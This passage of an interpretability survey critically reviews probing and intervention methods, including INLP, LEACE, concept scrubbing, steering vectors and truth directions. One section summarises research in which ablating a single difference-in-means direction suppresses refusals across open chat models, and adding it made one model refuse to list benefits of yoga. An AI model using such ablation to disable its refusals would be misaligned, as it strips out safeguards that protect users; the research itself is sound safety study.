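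Probes could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.12 per cent accuracy, yet removing this information changed word accuracy only from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, there is no evidence that BERT's output layer uses it. This result applies only to the last step of the computation, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information.

Coarse part of speech gives the opposite result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 to 5 points for removing 264 random directions. Giving the tags back restored the accuracy. Named entities (labels for people, places and organisations) and fine part of speech also pass the test, although for fine part of speech, removing random directions does nearly half as much damage as erasing the property. The recovery figures need a higher benchmark than the original 94 per cent, because the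 retrained output layer has correct labels that BERT never had. Even without erasure, the extra labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Against this higher benchmark, accuracy does not fully recover for fine part of speech.

Grammatical relations barely pass the rule. Accuracy fell to 7.05 after INLP and to 12.31 after random removal, so random removal alone produced a drop about 94 per cent as large. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to only 73.78. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this information is important for word prediction, but the test leaves only 30 of 768 dimensions, so it can hardly distinguish losing grammar from losing almost everything.

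They then hid the words, which is closer to how BERT was trained. For grammatical relations, INLP now went through 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions. Word accuracy fell from about 57 per cent to exactly 4.67 per cent under both targeted and random removal, so by their rule there is no evidence of use. Removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.89 per cent, compared with 57.46 for random removal. This gap is small and comes without error bars, but it counts as evidence of use under the same rule, whereas the results for visible words did not.

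The best evidence in the study comes from the mistakes BERT made after losing coarse part-of-speech information. On hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78.01 to 4.28 per cent for conjunctions and from 82.29 to 16.64 for determiners, but only from 42.91 to 34.26 for nouns. In some sentences, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. One would expect this pattern if the model had lost information about which kind of word belongs in a slot. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it would not obviously produce the same pattern.

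Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop in word accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Damage to features that correlate with the property

A drop in performance supports a claim of use only if the erasure removed the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that INLP can fail to meet this condition even in favourable circumstances. They imagine a classifier that predicts people's professions from an activation with two entries, one reflecting profession and the other gender. The classifier uses only the profession entry, but the two entries are correlated in the data. To test whether the classifier uses gender, a researcher trains a gender probe and projects its direction out of the activation.

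Kumar and colleagues prove that a gender probe may give weight to profession even when the gender entry alone predicts gender perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If profession happens to separate those nearest examples by gender, a probe can widen its margin by giving profession some weight. The probe's direction then tilts towards profession, and projecting it out removes some of the profession information and mixes gender into what is left. This makes the classifier less accurate, so a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

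To test this on real models, they trained classifiers on data in which the property took only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP should not have affected this classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for the erasure, it eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60 per cent.

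Stopping INLP early can make a classifier depend more on the property that INLP is supposed to remove. Kumar and colleagues showed this in an artificial task where a classifier had to detect number words and sentence length was the correlated property, with the two labels agreeing in 80 per cent of cases. At the point in the erasure where the classifier's accuracy first dropped, changing the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

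Kumar and colleagues count any drop in accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property, without Elazar and colleagues' controls. A comparison with removing random directions would probably not have helped, because random directions rarely overlap with the profession information, so removing them does less damage than removing the tilted probe's direction. Giving the gender label back to the model is a better check, because the label cannot fully replace lost information about profession. However, if gender and profession agree in 80 per cent of cases, a retrained output layer could reach 80 per cent accuracy from the gender label alone, which a researcher might mistake for a partial recovery.

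The same worry applies to removing part-of-speech information from BERT. Part-of-speech tags correlate strongly with word identity, so directions that predict the tag also help to tell words apart. An output layer needs to tell words apart to reproduce a visible word. Removing those directions may therefore hurt the layer's performance even if the layer does not use grammar.

### Information that survives the erasure

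Amnesic probing can also miss a property that the model does use. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network may encode a property in a way that no linear probe detects. Suppose that two entries of an activation, $a$ and $b$, are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that a word is plural when they differ. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) code:

| $a$ | $b$ | Number |
|---|---|---|
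| $+1$ | $+1$ | singular |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | singular |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | plural |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | plural |

Singular and plural words have the same average activation, $(0,0)$. Logistic regression can do no better here than give every word a probability of one half, so INLP finds nothing to remove. But two units of an MLP are enough to recover the number, because

$$\max(0, a-b) + \max(0, b-a)$$

equals 2 for plural words and 0 for singular ones. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it performs at chance. With linear probes that is not true, and they acknowledge elsewhere that their method removes only linear information.

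When they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, again with visible words, probes on the later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The information must have survived in a form that later layers could make linear again. How often this matters in practice is less certain. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) observes that linear projections seem to remove concepts well even when the predictor that follows is nonlinear.

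The erased information may also be stored at another token position. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", an early attention head might copy the grammatical number of "boy" to the position of "with". Erasing number at "boy" in a later layer leaves that copy intact, and another head can read it when the model predicts the verb. Applying the same projection at every position may not solve the problem, because INLP learns its directions from each token's own label and "with" has no grammatical number. Elazar and colleagues also did not edit the special tokens that BERT adds to each input, so copies could have survived there. This doesn't affect the results in the table above, because no attention heads operate after the last layer. But in earlier layers, a small drop may mean only that the model got the information from somewhere else.

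### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so many directions because each of its probes looks for a direction that separates the classes well, which is usually not the direction in which their average activations differ. Projecting it out leaves part of the difference in averages for the next probe to find. That difference makes the property linearly decodable. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every value of the property has the same average activation. A linear probe's average prediction for a class is its prediction at that class's average activation, and a convex loss is never smaller on average than the loss on the average prediction. If all the averages coincide, the probe therefore cannot do better than one that ignores its input.

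Mean projection removes the difference directly. For a property with two values, it takes the difference $\delta$ between their average activations and subtracts the component along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top h}{\delta^\top \delta}\,\delta.$$

For a property with more than two values, the method computes one direction per value by subtracting the average of everything else from the average for that value. A single step then makes all the averages equal.

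LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, but changes the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. In its general form,

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{hz}} W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]),$$

where $W$ is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their entries do not correlate. $\Sigma_{hz}$ holds the covariances between the activation's entries and the property, and $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the property. The formula centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the property, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result.

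The relation to mean projection is easier to see when the property has only two values. If the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mathbb{E}[h])}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

Both methods shift each activation along the same direction, $\delta$, but by different amounts. Mean projection sets the component along $\delta$ to zero, even if most of the variation in that component is unrelated to the property. LEACE uses the covariances to estimate how much of that variation is related to the property.

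The guarantee covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples correctly after erasure has made the class averages equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for singular words, while for plural words it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a plural word outranks a singular one 90 per cent of the time. Erasure also leaves the XOR code intact, because its class averages were already equal.

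Exact erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlated features either. If the averages are equal, nothing in the activation can covary with the property, so if plural sentences tend to be longer, the eraser has to remove that association from any direction that tracks length. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which linear methods removed task-relevant information along with the concept. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer method called SPLINCE makes the averages equal while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. That helps an engineer who wants to keep a classifier working, but using it to test whether a model uses a property would require deciding in advance which information to preserve.

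Belrose and colleagues reran amnesic probing for part of speech on BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and probes could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common tag. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 most important for unmasked words, by comparing INLP with the removal of random directions at each layer. Their control had therefore partly compensated for INLP's imprecision.

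Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. Starting at the first layer makes it harder for the model to copy a property elsewhere before the eraser reaches it. On LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also guarantees equal averages raised it to 3.24. Since both erasers remove all the linear information about part of speech, much of the difference between their losses must come from other information the older one destroyed.

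The results for Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, suggest that even LEACE can do more than remove grammar. Scrubbing raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model from 0.62 to 3.20, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the damage probably comes from activations unlike any that occurred in training, a problem that also affects circuit experiments.

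### Repeating the test with better erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the full procedure with all three erasers and both controls. They used the three properties for which the original data were available, again with BERT and visible words. Before any edit it got 94.12 per cent of words right:

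| Eraser | Edit | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Property removed | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| INLP | Random removal | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | Property removed | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Mean projection | Random removal | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | Property removed | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| LEACE | Random removal | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

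Random removal did more damage than INLP in two of the three cases, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule, INLP provides evidence of use only for coarse part of speech. Random removal never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE. Restoring the labels for grammatical relations brought accuracy to 87.06 per cent after INLP, compared with 96.75 per cent after mean projection and 96.58 per cent after LEACE.

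INLP's two failures arose because the random control deleted more than the erasure it was supposed to match. In this replication, INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine part of speech. Random directions almost never overlap, so removing 779 of them deletes a 768-dimensional vector completely. The resulting accuracy, 4.67 per cent, is the same as Elazar and colleagues got when they deleted everything. INLP's learned directions can overlap, so removing the same nominal number leaves part of the vector.

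The newer methods give positive results for all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE reduced performance by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study. For coarse part of speech, the drop was 4 points instead of 32. Most of the drop in the 2020 study therefore seems to have come from the removal method. Some of it may still reflect the model's use of these properties, since INLP destroys so many dimensions that it could also erase nonlinear encodings that LEACE leaves intact.

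Mean projection and LEACE give different effect sizes. Removing fine part-of-speech information lowers performance by 29 points with one method and 23 with the other. A researcher can therefore say with some confidence that removing the linear information hurts performance, but much less about how important the property is. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal problems. They warn that a few extreme activations can shift a class average away from most of the class, which also shifts the direction that mean projection removes.

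### Completeness and selectivity

A researcher can also check the edited activations before looking at the model's behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed two scores for this. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changed the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserved other properties.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The interventions targeted the subject's grammatical number and were meant to preserve the number of the nearer noun. To score the results, they trained a separate validation probe for each noun's number on sentences where the two numbers were statistically independent, so that neither probe could use the other noun's number as a shortcut.

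For a removal, the validation probe should become completely unsure. If the property has $k$ values and the probe's prediction after the edit is $\hat p$, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, u),$$

where $u$ gives every value the same probability and TV (total variation) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For an intervention that switches the property to a new value, the target distribution puts all its probability on that value, and completeness is one minus the distance to it. Selectivity falls from 1 towards 0 as the other property's probe changes its predictions. The harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$, gives an overall score that they call reliability.

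At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, which gives a reliability of 0.46. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes each activation to the other side of their boundaries, so that a singular subject looks plural. AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, for a reliability of 0.83. Methods that followed the gradient of an MLP probe did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but worse in the last three, where they also changed the number of the nearer noun. No method was reliable in every layer.

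Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a property may be the wrong kind of intervention. An English noun is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to an activation in which the subject has no number. Switching between singular and plural at least produces something like the activation for a possible sentence.

That argument seems sound to me, but the completeness scores support it less than they appear to. Suppose an edit made every activation identical, leaving no information, and the validation probe gave "singular" a 90 per cent probability each time. The total variation distance from an even split would be 0.4, so completeness would be only 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that the probe responds oddly to unfamiliar activations, a possibility that Canby and colleagues raise. They also tested only INLP and one other removal method, not mean projection or LEACE, so their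 conclusion about removal in general goes beyond their data.

Switching a property also helps distinguish a model's use of that property from general damage, without relying on a validation probe. If BERT uses the subject's number, switching a singular subject to plural should make it choose "lock" over "locks", whereas general damage would push it towards guessing, which gets about half of these choices right. For most of the intervention strengths tested, AlterRep reduced accuracy at choosing the right verb form from 98.62 per cent to nearly zero.

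Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Pythia model. They moved the activation in whatever direction most increased the model's preference for one verb form over the other, without an intervention probe. This method had higher reliability than earlier ones on two collections of grammatical tests, but it is close to circular as a test of whether the model uses a property. At the last layer, the direction is the difference between the output weights for, say, "are" and "is", so moving along it favours "are" by construction, whether or not the model ordinarily uses the subject's number to choose its verbs.

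## Steering and ablating along a probe's direction

Researchers who find a direction with a probe often push activations along it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If pushing along a direction that separates true statements from false ones makes a model label false statements as true, this shows that the intervention can change the model's answers. It does not by itself show that the model normally uses that direction to classify statements.

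### What a successful push shows

Write steering as $h + \lambda v$, with activation $h$, direction $v$ and strength $\lambda$, and let $s$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "true" over "false". If the push is small, the score changes by about

$$\Delta s \approx \lambda\, v^\top \nabla s,$$

where $\nabla s$ records how strongly the score responds to each entry of the activation. The component of $h$ along $v$ on ordinary prompts does not appear in this formula. If that component is nearly the same on every prompt, it cannot explain why the model treats one prompt differently from another, however well the push works.

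The model normally uses the direction only if its component along $v$ varies with the concept and later layers respond to variation of that size. A probe tests for the variation and steering tests for the response, but a direction can pass both tests and still play no part in the model's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows this with a tiny network. One hidden unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and another connects to the output but is normally dormant. A direction halfway between them carries information because of the disconnected unit and moves the output because of the dormant one.

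The same thing may happen in language models. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction in one MLP reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP gave −8 per cent. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. As one check, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. If the effect survives, this illusion probably does not explain it.

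### The case for truth and refusal directions

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying concepts through patterns across many neurons, without first breaking the network down into its parts. They looked for representations of truthfulness, morality and emotion, and of processes such as lying and power-seeking. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), researchers usually compare activations on contrasting inputs, as with refusal, and use the difference to control behaviour.

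In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this approach to Meta's LLaMA-2 models. To choose which activations to study, they gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The copied activations shifted the prediction at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. They concentrated on the end of the statement, because an activation there can summarise the whole claim.

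A probe trained on true and false statements might detect probable text instead of true text. For statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63, and a set of non-factual texts with likely or unlikely endings. Testing probes across sets like these makes it harder to mistake probability for truth.

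Marks and Tegmark took the truth direction to be the difference $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ between the average activations for true and false statements. Logistic regression can miss this direction even on clean data, because it tilts away from other features that overlap with truth, much like the gender probes of Kumar and colleagues. The tilt helps with classification, and Marks and Tegmark classify along $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, when the test data resemble the training data. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore be a poor choice for intervening on it.

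Marks and Tegmark's interventions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-in-means directions were about as accurate as those from other probes but had larger effects on the output. This is good evidence that the directions influence the models' answers about truth, though they do not always represent truth in general. The direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, while both kinds of statement shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something more superficial, such as a close association between two terms.

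Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They tested each vector on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, without changing much else.

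Ablating the chosen vector at every layer and position also reduced refusals on 100 new harmful instructions, and adding it at a single layer caused refusals on 100 new harmless ones. With the vector added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Finding both effects across many models is stronger evidence than a single demonstration of steering, and testing on new prompts makes overfitting an unlikely explanation.

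However, Arditi and colleagues chose each vector for its effect on refusal, so the success of steering does not independently confirm what the probe detected. They call the direction necessary and sufficient, but it need not be unique. *Minionese* summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. Joad and colleagues used SAEs to examine their 11 refusal directions and describe a shared core of features, plus category-specific features that shape the style of the refusal.

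There are also theoretical reasons to expect such directions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a toy one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text makes better predictions about what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues report a similar pattern in pretrained models, but their account describes only one way a truth direction could arise.

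Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make a more general argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Attention heads and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps, so any feature these maps can recover must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. Their theorem assumes the feature is linearly decodable, so it cannot show that every feature a model uses has this form. In one of their experiments, a small transformer learned modular division with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent.

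### Prompts on which steering backfires

Most early steering studies reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of which used two-choice questions to test for a trait or opinion. Each vector was the average difference between the activations at the answer that showed the trait and at the other answer. They then added the vector at one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

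They tested seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven results is the prompt's steerability. A working vector should give a clearly positive slope, because positive steering should produce more of the trait and negative steering less. Testing only one strength would not show whether the effect grows steadily as strength increases.

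For several datasets, the slope was negative on nearly half the prompts, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. The answer format explained part of this variation. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the data used to build the vectors. A vector that works mainly when the right answer is "Yes" may encode something about saying yes along with the intended trait.

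The vectors transferred reasonably well to prompts with added instructions to show or suppress the trait. Steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 across Llama's datasets and 0.69 across Qwen's, although the vectors were usually weaker on the changed prompts. They tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, but this relationship was weak. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the causes of these failures, adds that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering, which is a drawback when the goal is to make a model do something new.

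According to the summary in *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), Da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that steering results vary across models and methods, and Ye and colleagues (2026) found that success can depend on where the activations used to build the vector come from. A positive average effect in one model with one kind of prompt is therefore weak support for a general claim about a concept.

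### Random directions and side effects

Even a reliable effect might come from disturbing the model in general. The usual control is to add a random direction of the same length. But two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues measure the disturbance on neutral prompts by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after steering. For a small push of size $c$ along $v$, this is approximately

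$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. They adjusted $c$ for every vector until $\kappa$ was about 0.1, so that real and random vectors disturbed neutral outputs equally.

One experiment tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, at one layer of Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the model's score by 4.23 on average, while random directions raised it by 1.12, or 26.5 per cent as much. A random direction is equally likely to point either way, so an effect that reversed with the direction would average out to zero. Much of the 1.12 therefore probably comes from general disruption. Disruption cannot account for the vector's whole effect, because none of the 320 random directions matched that effect and reversing the vector lowered the score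 by 3.90.

However, beating random directions does not show that the vector is the right one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to any given vector, so the comparison leaves out directions that are partly aligned with it. When Luo and colleagues pooled all their control directions, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85 per cent. Many directions could therefore beat random ones, including some that are only weakly aligned with the real vector.

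In a stricter control, they rebuilt the vector after randomly choosing which member of each contrasting pair to label sycophantic. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector's effect missed the significance threshold they had fixed in advance. But a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, so it may have missed the threshold only because the control vectors were too similar to it.

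Luo and colleagues also tested whether the vectors' effects matched their label. They wrote prompts about 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, so testing only those prompts would have shown four successes. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score when the user was right. These vectors seem to have made the model contradict users whether or not they were mistaken.

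On new data based on a fact-checking benchmark, the effect on the continuous score passed the test in one of three models, and the effect on accuracy passed in none. Three models and one behaviour are too few to judge steering in general, but they show that steering can pass a test on a continuous score without passing it on accuracy.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* combines several controls in one experiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on images use vision-related representations when they reason about text alone. They computed the direction between the average text and image representations and ablated it. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on navigation puzzles fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had as selective an effect.

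Ablating a direction also removes more from an activation that has a large component along it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their ablation with random ablations that removed the same energy (squared length). Across the early layers, ablating their direction hurt spatial tasks 15.2 points more than symbolic ones, while the matched random ablations gave an average difference of −1.9 points. Where a model required choosing an ablation strength, they repeated the choice on half of the questions and confirmed the effect on the other half. This guards against trying several strengths and reporting one that worked by chance.

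These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, but ablating decodable information may still have no selective effect. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that process images along separate pathways for understanding and generation. They could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but ablating the directions they found there did not selectively impair spatial reasoning, whereas ablating a single direction from the generation pathway did.

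### Matching brackets without the depth direction

In a formal task, researchers know exactly which variables describe the input. In the workshop paper *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". Each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and at most about 138,000 parameters.

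Sharma and colleagues studied three variables. Depth is the number of brackets currently open. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The top of the stack is the most recent unclosed bracket, and its type determines which closing bracket is allowed. The main network matched brackets at least ten positions apart almost perfectly.

A linear probe on the network's final activations predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67. The distance probe's correlation was only 0.35, and its squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average, so distance was barely decodable. To find the top of the stack, Sharma and colleagues looked directly at the second layer's attention. At closing brackets, about 98 per cent or more of the attention weight was on the matching opening bracket.

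Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Cutting the attention connection to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random connection. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention to the top of the stack is causally necessary, but that depth and distance are not, even though they can be decoded.

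The contrast is impressive, but the two edits are not equivalent. Cutting the connection to the matching bracket blocks everything attention would bring from it, including its type, which is the answer. Cutting a random connection should do little harm, because such a connection usually has almost no attention weight. The attention result establishes which route the network uses, but not whether depth helped determine that route.

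The random controls for the residual stream are harder to interpret. Removing a few random dimensions was far more harmful than removing the same number found by the distance probe:

| Dimensions removed, of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance probe | Accuracy lost, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

In a 64-dimensional network, a random subspace is likely to overlap with information that the task needs. The table therefore shows that the network does not tolerate every small deletion, and suggests that the distance probe found dimensions with unusually little influence on the answer. The network may still use distance, because the information could survive in other dimensions, as it did after a single round of INLP. The losses also varied greatly at 16 and 32 dimensions.

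Another experiment gives more direct reason for doubt. Attention weights depend on queries and keys, vectors that the head computes from the residual stream and that determine which positions it attends to. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable information, which is in tension with their headline. However, they compare this result with the residual-stream ablation, which was much less harmful. They do not compare it with removing random parts of the queries and keys, and random deletions had already proved damaging elsewhere in the network.

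The location of the edits may explain the discrepancy. The probes read the output of the last layer. If Sharma and colleagues also ablated the directions there, attention had already found the matching bracket, so removing the depth information could no longer affect the search. Elazar and colleagues faced the same limitation when they erased grammatical information after BERT's last layer.

The edits also seem to have missed a variable that the network must use, the type of the top bracket. A probe could read this type from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction did much less harm than cutting the attention connection. The network needs the type to choose the right closing bracket, and its output layer reads only the residual stream, so the ablation must have left enough of the information there. Because the test failed to detect the network's use of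 the top bracket, it cannot give strong evidence that the network does not use depth.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network trained to match verbs to subjects in simple sentences. Cutting one attention connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks trained with different random seeds, while the fourth also used the other layer. Both this task and the bracket task require the network to retrieve a single token, which favours attention as the explanation. The results might differ for tasks that require combining several pieces of information.

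### Which features carry a truth probe's effect

A direction that affects a model's behaviour may still include parts that don't contribute to the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE with 16,384 features to decompose a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their preprint covers one model and one layer. They told the model to judge factual statements deceptively and measured its preference for "True" over "False". The direction ranked true statements above false ones 98 per cent of the time.

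They ranked the SAE features in two ways. For a probe with weight vector $w$ and a feature with direction $d_i$, the probe ranking uses $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how closely the feature lines up with the probe. The gradient ranking uses the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". This estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would produce fewer than one.

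Tiwari and colleagues then removed selected features from the activation by computing

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i,$$

where $S$ is the selected set. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random features 1 per cent. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" throughout.

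The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, about 1.4 times the 8.5 per cent for probe-only features, while random features flipped 1.0 per cent. Without error bars for this split, it is hard to know how stable the difference is.

The method of selection favours the shared features. Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly because small changes to them move $M$, and then counted a flip whenever $M$ changed sign. Using different statements for the test prevents overfitting to particular statements, but it does not make the selection independent of the outcome. On the other hand, gradient selection alone is not enough to produce the result. The 16 features with the highest gradients flipped fewer answers than the shared set of the same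 size:

| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers flipped, per cent | Relative change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by contribution to probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Closest to probe direction | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

A high gradient means that changing a feature would have an effect, but removing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. This also makes the random control easy to beat, because an SAE sets nearly all its features to zero on any given input, so 16 random ones will often be inactive. The features closest to the probe are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore does not explain the shared features'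 advantage.

Tiwari and colleagues also cite the direction of the flips as evidence of specific control. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. But the model had initially answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times, so the flip rates were about 12 and 4 per cent, a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts. A general push towards "False" could produce the same pattern even if it depended little on whether each statement was true.

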